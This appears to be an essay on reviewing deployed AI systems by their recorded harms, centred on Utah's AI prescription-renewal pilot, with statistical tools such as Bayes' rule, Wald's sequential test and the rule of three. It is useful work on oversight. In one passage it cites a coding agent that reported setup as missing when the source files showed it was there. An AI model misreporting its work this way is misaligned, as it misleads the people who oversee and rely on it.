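# Judging Deployed AI Systems by Their Observed Harms: When to Keep, Restrict or Replace a System That Cannot Be Inspected

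## What the reviewer sees and has to decide

Outcome review means judging a system by the record of what happened when people used it, especially the harms. Health regulators, transport agencies, hospitals and companies all review AI systems this way, often because they can't see how a system reaches its decisions. The reviewer, whoever decides whether the system stays in use, has to work from a count of harms that depends on both the system's design and chance. Over a year, a carelessly designed system may hurt nobody while a well-designed one does.

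### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic handle prescription renewals. The patient proves who they are, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or deal with controlled substances. Utah law normally leaves this work to licensed clinicians, so the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a twelve-month agreement under which the licensing authority does not enforce the usual rules.

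The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report every month how many requests its system accepted and denied, how often the physicians who checked those decisions agreed with them, and what users complained about. Doctronic must also report any adverse health outcomes from renewals that it becomes aware of, and it has promised to log every decision point and keep the logs open to review. Utah's officials therefore see more than a tally of harms, and probably more than most reviewers do. But the terms don't have the state examine the model itself, and officials can't tell from past cases alone what it would do with a patient unlike any so far.

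According to the status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office had two monthly reports about three months in, and neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic graded the cases where the system and the physician disagreed between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that by five months the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians had agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result.

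In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension of the pilot. The officials refused, saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They kept the power to modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

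### Why the policy stays out of sight

The officials do not have the system's policy, which is the rule, explicit or learned, by which it turns inputs into actions. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, write a policy as a function *f* from the features of a case to a decision. For a lender, the features are an applicant's financial history and the decision is whether to extend credit. For the Utah system, the features are the patient's medicines and answers, and the decision is whether to renew the prescription or call in a physician. A reviewer who could read *f* could check how it treats an elderly patient on two interacting drugs before the system encountered such a patient.

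The most obvious obstacle is commercial secrecy. Gillis and colleagues note that a firm may be unable to share its algorithm's details for privacy or intellectual property reasons. Utah classifies Doctronic's application as a protected record, which limits what the public can see but not what the Office can see. Hospitals may also soon know less about the predictive tools they buy. Federal rules have required certified health-record systems to disclose details of a predictive tool's development and performance, but according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. A draft Utah law would instead require hospitals to obtain this information before they deploy any tool.

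Many buyers also use a model only through its vendor's interface, sending inputs to the vendor's computers and getting outputs back. They can try as many inputs as they can afford, but they never have a copy of the model and may not notice when the vendor changes it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more or less accepts this in *Manage*, its guidance on managing AI risk, which recommends testing third-party systems in ways that support transparency "without exposing proprietary algorithms".

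Even with full access to a modern model, a reviewer would find a very large collection of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs were good. Nobody wrote down the rule the model follows, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what the numbers do. A regulator therefore relies on simplified descriptions, such as a ranking of which inputs matter most, a simpler stand-in model, or the system's behaviour on a limited set of test cases.

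How much a description helps depends on what it leaves out. Gillis and colleagues imagine a lender choosing among a risky rule that lends widely, a conservative rule that lends only to very safe borrowers, and an imprecise rule that adds pointless noise. For a regulator worried about reckless lending, even a crude summary would be enough if it distinguished the risky rule from the other two. A summary that distinguished only the imprecise rule would be no help, because it would group the risky rule with the conservative one.

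### Harm rates, options and the alternative

Without the policy, the reviewer has to rely on harm counts, which mean little until they are divided by exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the harms occurred, in miles, patients or queries. The harm rate is the *expected* number of harms per unit of exposure. It depends on the system and its setting, while the observed count also depends on chance. The setting matters a lot in Utah. While physicians there check every renewal before it goes out, they catch some errors, so any harms recorded so far reflect the system and physician together, and the rate for the system working alone could be higher. Here, "good design" means a low underlying harm rate and "poor design" means a high one.

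NIST lists four general responses to a risk (accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid it) and advises organisations to have ways to bypass or deactivate a system that misbehaves. For a reviewer with one system in front of them, the choices come down to something like this:

- Keep the system as it is, as Utah did when the medical board asked for a suspension.
- Restrict it. Utah later dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, as reported in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot also began under a restriction that loosens by stages: physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand, for the next 1,000 afterwards, and from then on in a monthly sample of 5–10%.
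- Demand a fix. If Doctronic fails an obligation, the Office can ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agreement lapses if the company cannot produce an adequate one.
- Replace it with another system. In October 2026 Utah announced a pilot by a second company, August AI, for the same kind of renewals, starting with about 148 medicines, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.
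- Withdraw it and hand the work back to people. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The reviewer has to compare each of these choices with what would happen otherwise. For withdrawal, that means asking how patients would get their medicine without the system. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some patients go without medicine because refills are slow to arrive. The company has an obvious interest in describing the situation this way, but it is hard to dispute that missed medicine injures people. Physicians make mistakes too, so a standard of zero harm would rule them out as well.

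The benchmark is the harm rate of the alternative. Utah's agreement uses a rougher substitute, physicians' decisions on the same cases. That is much easier to measure, but a 91% match with physicians doesn't show how often both were wrong.

When the alternative is another AI system, the reviewer has to consider the replacement pool, meaning the systems a substitute would come from and their mix of good and poor designs. For renewals in Utah the pool is tiny, and nobody outside the companies knows much about the mix. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI's pilot is much like Doctronic's. In both, prescribers at first review refills before they reach the patient, and later review them after the patient has received them. Similar review procedures are not evidence that the two systems are equally safe.

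The reviewer can make either of two errors, wrongful replacement (removing a well-designed system that had bad luck) or wrongful retention (keeping a poorly designed one that had good luck). For a given amount of exposure, a stricter reviewer makes the first error more often and the second less often.

### An invented example, and Bayes' rule

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good design causes 1 harm per 10,000 uses and a poor one causes 3. Suppose also that 70% of the available systems are good, but the reviewer can't tell from outside which ones. The reviewer picks a system at random, watches it for 10,000 uses, and counts three harms. That is the average for a poor design, but good designs sometimes cause three harms too. If harms occur independently, the chance that this system is poor rises from 30% to about 61%.

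Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine what the reviewer believed beforehand with what the record adds:

P(good | record) = P(record | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(record | good) × P(good) + P(record | poor) × P(poor)]

The reviewer still needs the probability of this record under each design. If harms occur independently of one another, their counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events. The chance of exactly three harms in 10,000 uses is then 6.1% for a good design and 22.4% for a poor one. The record is therefore about 3.7 times as probable under a poor design as under a good one. This likelihood ratio is all the evidence the record can provide about which design the system has.

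Out of 1,000 systems, 700 are good, and about 43 of those will show three harms. About 67 of the 300 poor systems will too. So about 110 systems will show three harms, and 43 of them, or 39%, are good. A reviewer who replaces every system with three harms will remove a good one roughly four times in ten.

Replacing the system may still be right. Given a 39% chance of a good design, the expected harm rate of the current system is 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 3, or about 2.2 per 10,000 uses. If 70% of the systems on offer are good, a replacement picked at random averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, and the reviewer should switch if switching is cheap. If the better vendors have left the market and only 30% of the systems still on offer are good, a replacement averages 2.4, and the reviewer should keep the suspect system. The decision changes even though the current system's record and the reviewer's belief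 about it are the same in both cases.

The same calculation applies when no harm has been observed. Utah's two phases of close review cover 1,250 patients. With the invented harm rates and one use per patient, a good design would get through both phases without any harm 88% of the time, and a poor one 69% of the time. A result with no harms would raise the reviewer's confidence that the design is good from 70% to only 75%. Nobody knows the true harm rates in Utah, but if serious harms are roughly this rare, a few months without one is weak evidence of a good design.

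### Selection and discipline

So far the reviewer has used the record for selection, which means learning which systems are good and keeping those. Utah's officials similarly described their job as evaluating whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve relief from the rules. A reviewer can also use the record for discipline, which means using the threat of replacement to make a developer take more care. Legal liability also gives developers a reason to take care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, bars the company from disclaiming responsibility for injuries in its terms of service.

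The two aims can conflict. For selection, the reviewer should drop a system only when its likely substitute is better. But to discipline developers, the reviewer must carry out the threat once harms pass the announced line, even if they privately suspect bad luck, because developers will learn to ignore threats that reviewers don't carry out. A harsh threat can also backfire. In Gillis and colleagues' lending example, a lender who faces a heavy penalty for bad results gives up the risky rule even when conditions are promising and the regulator would want it used.

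### Outcomes, inspection and process

Counting harms is only one way to review a system. In an inspection before release, the reviewer or their testers examine the trained system or run it on cases they choose. In a process review, the reviewer checks what data the developer trained the system on, what tests they ran, who monitors it after release and how that person responds to complaints.

Gillis and colleagues make a related distinction, grouping rules by whether they apply before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. They describe US car regulation as combining the last two, since regulators certify a model before production, then investigate how cars perform on the road and order recalls. They also note that whether borrowers default depends on the economy as well as the lender's algorithm, so a regulator who looks only at defaults "risks punishing the lender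 for bad luck rather than bad decisions". Inspection examines the lender's conduct more directly, but it usually costs more and faces all the obstacles to reading a policy.

Utah uses some of each. Medical professionals reviewed Doctronic's plan before launch and asked for changes, many of which went into the pilot. An outside red team, which attacks a system on purpose to find its weak points, reported potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. In October 2026 the state announced a network of independent evaluators. The outcome data come from the monthly reports.

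A reviewer can also use the results of one kind of review to decide whether to do another. In the lending example, the regulator sets a rule about which policy the lender may choose given its training data, but pays to check compliance only after the risky policy has been used in a bad economy. That happens a quarter of the time, so the expected cost of inspection is a quarter of the cost of checking every lender in advance, and the lender still makes the choice the regulator wants.

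## What a threshold on harms can and cannot separate

Most outcome reviews end in some kind of threshold. If a system causes a set number of harms in a given amount of use, the reviewer must remove it. This rule works best when the system never changes, every harm reaches the reviewer, and harms occur independently at a steady rate, so that the counts follow the Poisson distribution. Under those conditions, no other rule based on the record does better. Reviewers will still make many mistakes, because a handful of harms carries very little information.

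### Why the rule should be a threshold

Suppose a good design causes *a* harms per 10,000 uses on average, a poor one causes *b*, and the reviewer counts *k* harms over *t* blocks of 10,000 uses. For the good design, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* harms as (*at*)ᵏ × exp(−*at*) ÷ *k*!. For the poor design, put *b* in place of *a*. Divide the poor design's chance by the good design's, and most of the terms cancel:

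likelihood ratio = (*b*/*a*)ᵏ × exp(−(*b* − *a*)*t*)

In the invented example, with 1 and 3 harms per 10,000 uses, the ratio is 3ᵏ × exp(−2*t*). Each harm multiplies it by three, and every 10,000 uses divide it by about 7.4.

The likelihood ratio always rises with the number of harms, *k*, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio. If three harms justify replacement, four must justify it too, so the reviewer needs only a single cutoff. By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, a cutoff catches at least as many poor systems as any other rule that removes the same share of good ones. The dates of the harms don't affect the ratio, so three harms in one week count the same as three spread over a year, provided they are independent.

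So a cleverer formula won't rescue a reviewer whose threshold performs badly. They need more exposure, or evidence of another kind. This is what the count can tell them after 10,000 uses, if 70% of systems are good:

| Harms | Chance under a good design | Chance under a poor design | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the design is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 0.14 | 95% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 14.9% | 0.41 | 85% |
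| 2 | 18.4% | 22.4% | 1.22 | 66% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.4% | 3.65 | 39% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 35.3% | 18.6 | 11% |

If the reviewer can replace the current system with a new one from the same pool without any loss, they should do so whenever the current one has less than a 70% chance of being good, which is the case once two harms have been observed. Replacing systems at two harms removes 26% of the good ones and keeps 20% of the poor ones. Waiting until three harms removes only 8% of the good ones but keeps 42% of the poor ones.

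A cutoff of two protects the public only slightly better than a cutoff of three, but it makes three times as many good vendors lose their contracts. One round of review and replacement lowers the pool's average from 1.6 harms per 10,000 uses to 1.37 with a cutoff of two and 1.39 with a cutoff of three. A reviewer who could see every design would lower it to 1.18.

Good and poor designs are much easier to tell apart after more uses. Over 100,000 uses, a good design averages 10 harms and a poor one 30. Replacing every system with 18 or more harms removes about 1.4% of good systems and keeps about 0.7% of poor ones. If replacement is free, the best cutoff is 19, because exactly 18 harms are still slightly more probable under the good design. That cutoff removes about 0.7% of good systems and keeps about 1.3% of poor ones. But if the reviewer waits for 100,000 uses, a poor system injures an average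 of 30 people, compared with 3 over 10,000 uses.

The gap between the designs' harm rates matters just as much. To hold both errors to 5% with a single check, the reviewer needs about 52,000 uses if the poor design is three times as harmful as the good one, and roughly ten times as many if it is only 50% more harmful.

### How the cutoff moves

Replacing a system usually means retraining staff and rewriting contracts, and patients may go some weeks without the service. To compare this disruption with the benefit of switching, let *C* be the number of harms the reviewer would accept to avoid the disruption. Let *g* be the chance that the current system is good and *q* the share of good designs among the substitutes. Switching then prevents 2(*q* − *g*) harms per 10,000 uses on average, and the reviewer should switch if the total prevented over the rest of the system's service exceeds *C*.

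If the system has another 100,000 uses ahead of it, switching after two harms in the first 10,000 prevents about 0.9 harms in total. Switching after three prevents 6.2, after four 10.5, and no record could raise the figure above 14. A reviewer who would switch only to prevent at least five harms should therefore wait for the third harm, and one who requires fifteen should never switch. Reviewers should be more patient with a system close to retirement than with a new one with the same record, because a better substitute would have less time to prevent harms.

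If the current system came from the same pool as its substitutes and switching is free, the share of good systems in the pool doesn't affect the decision. The reviewer should replace the system exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds one, whether 90% of the pool is good or 10%. The share does matter if switching has a cost or if the market has changed since the reviewer chose the current system. The next table assumes free switching and varies the share of good substitutes, while keeping the current system's prior probability of being good at the original 70%.

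| Share of good designs among substitutes | Replace after 10,000 uses at | Replace after 100,000 uses at |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 harms | 20 harms |
| 50% | 3 harms | 19 harms |
| 70% | 2 harms | 19 harms |
| 90% | 1 harm | 17 harms |

When a system's record is short, the decision to keep or replace it depends heavily on what the reviewer believes about the substitutes on the market. If more than 95% of them were good, the reviewer should replace even a system with no harms on its short record. These beliefs hardly matter once the record is long.

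### What a clean record establishes

A reviewer who has seen no harm can still put an upper limit on the harm rate. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* harmless uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* very close to 3/*n*. So after *n* uses without harm, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Drug companies use this rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends it over rates calculated from voluntary reports.

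If each of Utah's 1,250 closely reviewed patients had one renewal and none was harmed, the ceiling would be 24 harms per 10,000 renewals, eight times the rate of the invented *poor* design.

Short runs of success prove even less. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, studied software that makes an AI agent ask a person before it takes a consequential action on a computer, and when that software could drop the requirement. A common rule is to drop it after ten clean approvals, but ten successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. The chance that the eleventh action fails is lower, about 8% if all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand.

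By the same calculation, an operator who will tolerate a 10% failure rate needs 29 clean runs. The figure is 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. The reviewer has to check far more runs than this, because one rejection resets the count to zero. An agent that fails exactly 2% of the time would need 965 reviews on average to reach 149 clean runs in a row. Every counted run is also one that a person approved, so, as Taneja and Weber point out, the record bounds the failure rate *under review*. The operator, like Utah's officials, wants to know the rate after review ends.

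An upper bound on a system's rate of harm is weaker than evidence about which of two designs the system has. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many independent clean trials it takes to distinguish a system that produces harm at some rate from one that produces it half as often. The paper is about pre-release tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to a record of use.

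| What the clean record has to do | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a system at the higher rate under a 5% chance of looking clean | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

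The 299 and 458 in the first column are easy to confuse. A system that causes harm in 1% of trials has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without causing any, and a system with half that rate has a 22% chance. A clean run of 299 trials is therefore about 4.5 times as probable under the better system. It takes 458 clean trials for that ratio to reach ten.

Kaur concludes that several public test suites are already large enough to support a claim of safety for harms that occur about once in a hundred trials. Rarer harms are harder to test for, because each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many trials.

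### Rare catastrophes

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most anyone can run. At that limit, if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run with no harms can't halve the odds. With 520 trials and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 if no harm occurs, which is very weak evidence, and 1.54 if one does. When harms are rare enough, a single harm is stronger evidence than any feasible run without one.

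Outcome records can cover far more uses than a test suite, and the uses are real, so nobody has to argue that the test questions resemble them. This advantage doesn't help much if the harm in question is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the invented poor design also causes, once in a million uses, a catastrophe a thousand times as bad as an ordinary harm. On average, this flaw adds the equivalent of 10 ordinary harms per 10,000 uses, more than three times the damage the reviewer can see. Yet there is a 90% chance that 100,000 uses pass without a catastrophe, in which case the reviewer would be judging the system on the smaller part of its harm.

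Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, consider a safe system and a harmful one that leave exactly the same record. Any rule based on that record must treat the two alike. If it withholds judgement 20% of the time, it approves or rejects both systems the other 80%, so its rate of approving the harmful system or its rate of rejecting the safe one must be at least 40%. The paper also simulates 272 matched pairs of deployments with identical audit files and opposite outcomes. Nine decision rules gave the same answers within each pair, as they had to when the files were identical. The simulations can't show how often real systems come in such pairs. But when the harm is a rare catastrophe, a harmful system is almost as likely as a safe one to leave a clean record of ordinary length.

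A catastrophe may also be of a kind that nobody thought to count. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they meet belongs to a species they haven't seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the share of sightings that are of species seen exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once across 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues give an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing when the limit is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than one that corrects the classic estimate for repeated checks.

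The limit applies to how often a new kind of failure will appear, not to how bad it will be. A developer could push the chance of an unseen failure below one in a thousand and still have missed one that would do serious harm.

Taneja and Weber do not let a clean record count for some actions, such as deleting a repository or changing access rights, because no number of successes makes an irreversible action reversible. Kaur recommends that laboratories say openly when a harm is too rare for clean results to certify, and name the other evidence they rely on. One option is to have a skilled attacker try to break the system. If the attacker's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean passive trials at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Those two percentages are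 hard to estimate, and a campaign that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence of safety.

### Checking every month

Reviewers usually look at a record more than once. Utah, for example, gets a report every month. Suppose the reviewer of the invented systems judges each new block of 10,000 uses on its own, with a cutoff of three. A good system fails 8% of blocks by chance, so it has a 57% chance of failing at least one block in ten. If the reviewer instead judged all 100,000 uses once, with a cutoff of 19, only 0.7% of good systems would be taken out of service.

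Checking the running total across all blocks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Reviewers usually use the p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the system is good. The p-value rises and falls by chance, so a reviewer who keeps recalculating it, and replaces the system the first time it drops below 5%, will eventually replace every good system, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

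The remedy is a sequential test, which a reviewer can check at any time without inflating the error rate. Abraham Wald published the original version in 1945. In the invented example it goes like this:

1. Before looking at any data, the reviewer fixes the two harm rates to tell apart (1 and 3 per 10,000 uses) and the error rates they can live with, say 5% for each kind of mistake.
2. They start the likelihood ratio at 1.
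3. At each check they update it to 3ᵏ × exp(−2*t*), using all harms and all exposure so far.
4. If the ratio has reached 20, which is 1 divided by 5%, they replace the system.
5. If it has fallen to 1/20, they clear the system.
6. Otherwise they keep the system and go on watching.

The figure of 20 works because, if the design is good, the ratio averages exactly 1 over all the records that might occur, however long the test runs. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 20 or more in at most a twentieth of cases. Ville's inequality extends that limit from a single moment to the whole history, so a good system's ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

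Three harms in 10,000 uses give a ratio of 3.7, so under this test the reviewer keeps watching. The reviewer replaces the system at the third harm only if it occurs within the first 1,500 uses, at the fourth only within 7,000, and at the fifth only within 12,500. The reviewer clears a system with no harms after 15,000 uses, and a system with one harm after 20,500. On average, it takes about 30,000 uses to clear a good system and 20,000 to 25,000 to catch a poor one, compared with 52,000 for a single check with similar error rates. Systems in between take longest. At about 1.8 harms per 10,000 uses, the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test may run for a very long time before giving what is in effect an arbitrary answer.

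Zhou and colleagues use the same running ratio to let auditors choose each test case based on earlier results, which ordinary statistical methods don't allow. An auditor who looks for the groups of users a system serves worst can sometimes reach a sound conclusion after as few as 20 cases. The ratio has other uses, including as the basis of payment contracts for developers.

Medicine has used this approach longest. Staff of the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which checks vaccination data every week, chose Wald's test partly because it seemed more sensitive than the alternatives, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. The version for adverse events in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* compares the background rate with a fixed multiple of it, which the analyst must choose in advance. A later variant, MaxSPRT, instead uses the increase that best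 fits the data at each look. This flexibility requires a stricter threshold, which analysts calculate beforehand from the planned number of looks, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains.

These tests also assume that counts don't change after the analyst has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the anchoring assumption, and late or corrected reports violate it. The methods are still rare in AI oversight. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes sequential tools for monitoring deployed models but notes that nobody has applied them to the evidence behind governance decisions. Detecting a system that *becomes* harmful after an update requires a different design, because favorable evidence from before the update stays in the ratio and offsets later evidence of harm.

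### Harms that come in clusters

The assumption that harms are independent is the most convenient so far and probably the least realistic. One software fault may injure several people before anyone notices. Suppose each failure of the invented systems harms two people, but failures are half as frequent, so the harm rates stay the same. With a cutoff of two harms, the reviewer removes 39% of good systems instead of 26%, and keeps 22% of poor ones instead of 20%. Both errors increase because the record holds half as many separate events, which give the reviewer less information than the same number of independent harms would.

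The solution here is to count incidents. Four harms in 10,000 uses give a likelihood ratio of 11 if they are independent, but only 3.3 if they came from two incidents. When the groups are less clear, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average cluster size and ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are. With clusters of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so Kaur's 299 clean trials would provide about as much evidence as 88 independent trials.

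An agent's errors on a long task may also cluster, because a mistake at one step feeds into the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place and later reported that some setup was missing when the source files showed it was there. Yan, Roze and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones. They used a Hawkes model, in which each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents by an amount that fades over time. On two collections of agent runs, the model predicted unseen incidents better than a matched model without that effect.

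The evidence is preliminary because one of the two comparisons rests on 52 incidents in 78 sessions, the labels are provisional, and the team had tried other specifications first. A model can also do better with memory because some tasks are harder than others, even if no error causes the next. Under either explanation, a reviewer who only counts harms should treat a burst of incidents as weaker evidence of a poor design than the same number spread out.

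### Shocks that hit every system

Sometimes harms rise everywhere at once because of a flu season, a drug shortage or, for a lender judged by its defaults, a recession. If a bad season doubles the harm rate of every system, a reviewer with a cutoff of two harms will remove 59% of the good ones.

Comparing the system with its peers partly corrects for such a shock. If two systems have equal exposure in the same season, the shock multiplies both rates and cancels out of their shares of the harm. If the designs are equal, each harm is equally likely to come from either system. If the first is poor and the second good, each harm has a three-in-four chance of coming from the first. When *k* of *n* harms come from the first system, the likelihood ratio for the second case against equal designs is 3ᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ. Six harms against two gives 2.8, whereas six harms in 10,000 uses, in a season known to be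 normal, would have given 99. Comparison with a single peer protects against the shock but loses most of the evidence. A dozen peers would recover much of it.

The peers also have to come from a comparable period. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's staff tried out their new method, the older whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis appeared to cause fewer seizures than the acellular vaccine that replaced it, which contradicted the earlier trials. The recorded seizure rate had been rising strongly over the years, most likely because data collection had improved, and this trend distorted the comparison.

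If every vendor builds on the same underlying AI model, a fault in that model raises harms across all their systems. A reviewer who looks only at differences between the systems will attribute the increase to outside conditions. For faults of this kind, the useful comparison is with people doing the same work without AI.

### Many systems and unequal harms

A regulator may have to watch hundreds of systems. If 100 systems are all good, there is an 85% chance that at least one will cause four or more harms in 10,000 uses. Taneja and Weber similarly point out that an operator who applies a 5% error rate to each of 100 types of action when granting permissions should expect to trust about five of them wrongly.

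A crude correction is to divide the error rate by the number of systems. In the sequential test, a reviewer with 100 systems would replace at a ratio of 2,000 instead of 20, which means nine harms in the first 10,000 uses instead of five. Poor systems would then stay in service much longer. Bayes' rule needs no such correction, because the chance that a system is good depends on its own record and the share of good systems in the pool, not on how many other systems are under review. But the reviewer needs an accurate estimate of that share. After four harms in 10,000 uses, a system has an 18% chance of being good if 70% of the pool is good, and an 82% chance if 98% is. A reviewer who overestimates the number of bad systems will mostly replace good systems that had bad luck.

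A threshold on total harm weighted by severity, with deaths counting far more than rashes, confuses how serious a harm is with how strongly it indicates a poor design. Suppose the good design causes one death per million uses and the poor one five, while ordinary harms are three times as common with the poor design. A death then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5 and an ordinary harm multiplies it by 3, so the death is only somewhat stronger evidence of a poor design, though it may matter a thousand times more. The reviewer does better to estimate the probability of a poor design from the unweighted evidence for each type of harm, and to use severity when deciding how much certainty to demand.

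Kaur gives a formula for that second step. If approving an unsafe system is *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one, a clean record must bring the likelihood ratio below 1 ÷ (*L* × the prior odds that the system is unsafe). With *L* at 100 and even prior odds, the record must cut those odds a hundredfold. This requires 915 clean trials for harms that occur once in a hundred trials and about 92,000 for harms that occur once in ten thousand.

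An overall harm rate can also hide harm concentrated in a small group. If 2% of users suffer ten times the normal harm, the overall rate of an otherwise good system rises only from 1 to 1.18 per 10,000. Behera and Payal tested a monitor that follows each group separately and has three main answers: deploy, hold, or cannot determine. They set the limit at a 15% harm rate and ran simulations that varied how far the true rate lay from the limit, how rare the affected group was, and how many outcomes went unreported. The monitor reliably separated safe from harmful systems within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 combinations. Their method of bounding the rate is cautious, and a sharper one would decide sooner, but a group that makes up 2% of users still supplies only 400 of those 20,000 observations. A reviewer who has to say yes or no for such a group will often be guessing, so the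 option to answer "cannot determine" is useful.

### A certified failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose licensing systems on statistical evidence of this sort. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. A tester then samples the system's outputs from outside and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system is certified if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate, and it must be tested again after any material update. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals and can be done before anyone is injured.

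The example is the vision system of a car with automatic emergency braking. The tester takes images that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies of each (with glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise) and records the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the curve to estimate the chance that an alteration would cause an error. The tester then averages these chances over the images and adds a margin for sampling error to get the bound. If the scores do not fit a bell curve even after a transformation, the guarantee no longer holds, and the tester has to narrow the conditions or find another method.

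Levy and Perl take their acceptable rate from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Sampling can't establish a rate that low. With Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the error margin, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. The clean-run formula needs far fewer samples, but still requires 4.6 billion trials without a failure. To support the method, they cite tests on networks small enough to check exactly, where its estimates came within 1% of the truth. That accuracy is good for failure rates of a few percent, but it isn't evidence that the method works for rates of one in a billion.

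The more basic objection, which Levy and Perl raise themselves, is that nobody has set the acceptable rate. They reviewed the main frameworks in the European Union, China and the United States, along with the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and found none that states in numbers how much risk is tolerable. They propose that no system be certified until an authority has published such a number. They compare it to a speed limit, which also implicitly accepts some deaths.

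Regulators are probably silent because an official who announces that one serious injury per 50,000 prescriptions is acceptable will have to defend that figure to the person injured. A relative threshold, such as no worse than physicians doing the same work, is easier to defend, but somebody then has to measure the physicians' harm rate, which takes as much exposure as measuring the system's. Under Kaur's formula, the authority must instead judge how many times worse a missed danger is than a needless delay.

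The comparison with aviation also leaves out that engineers can read an aircraft's code. As Levy and Perl describe it, engineers assign each function a tolerable failure rate according to how critical it is, and the developers then have to document and trace every step in building the software. That rate determines how much inspection the code gets. Regulators did not arrive at one failure in a billion hours by counting crashes, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years without a failure to demonstrate it at 95% confidence.

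## What changes when the developer responds to the rule

The calculations so far treat each system's design as fixed, either good or poor, and the reviewer tries to learn which. This suits a trained model that nobody is updating, because its quality does not depend on whether a hospital might drop it. But its developer can change how much it spends on testing, on staff who read complaints and on the computing power behind each answer, and it may do so once it knows the reviewer's rule.

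In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012, first published in 1999) calls one party accountable to another if the first is understood to have a duty to act on the second's behalf and the second can punish or reward it. A developer can be accountable to a reviewer in this sense. Much of the theory of how the developer will respond to the reviewer's rule comes from models of politicians facing re-election.

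### When a threat of removal works

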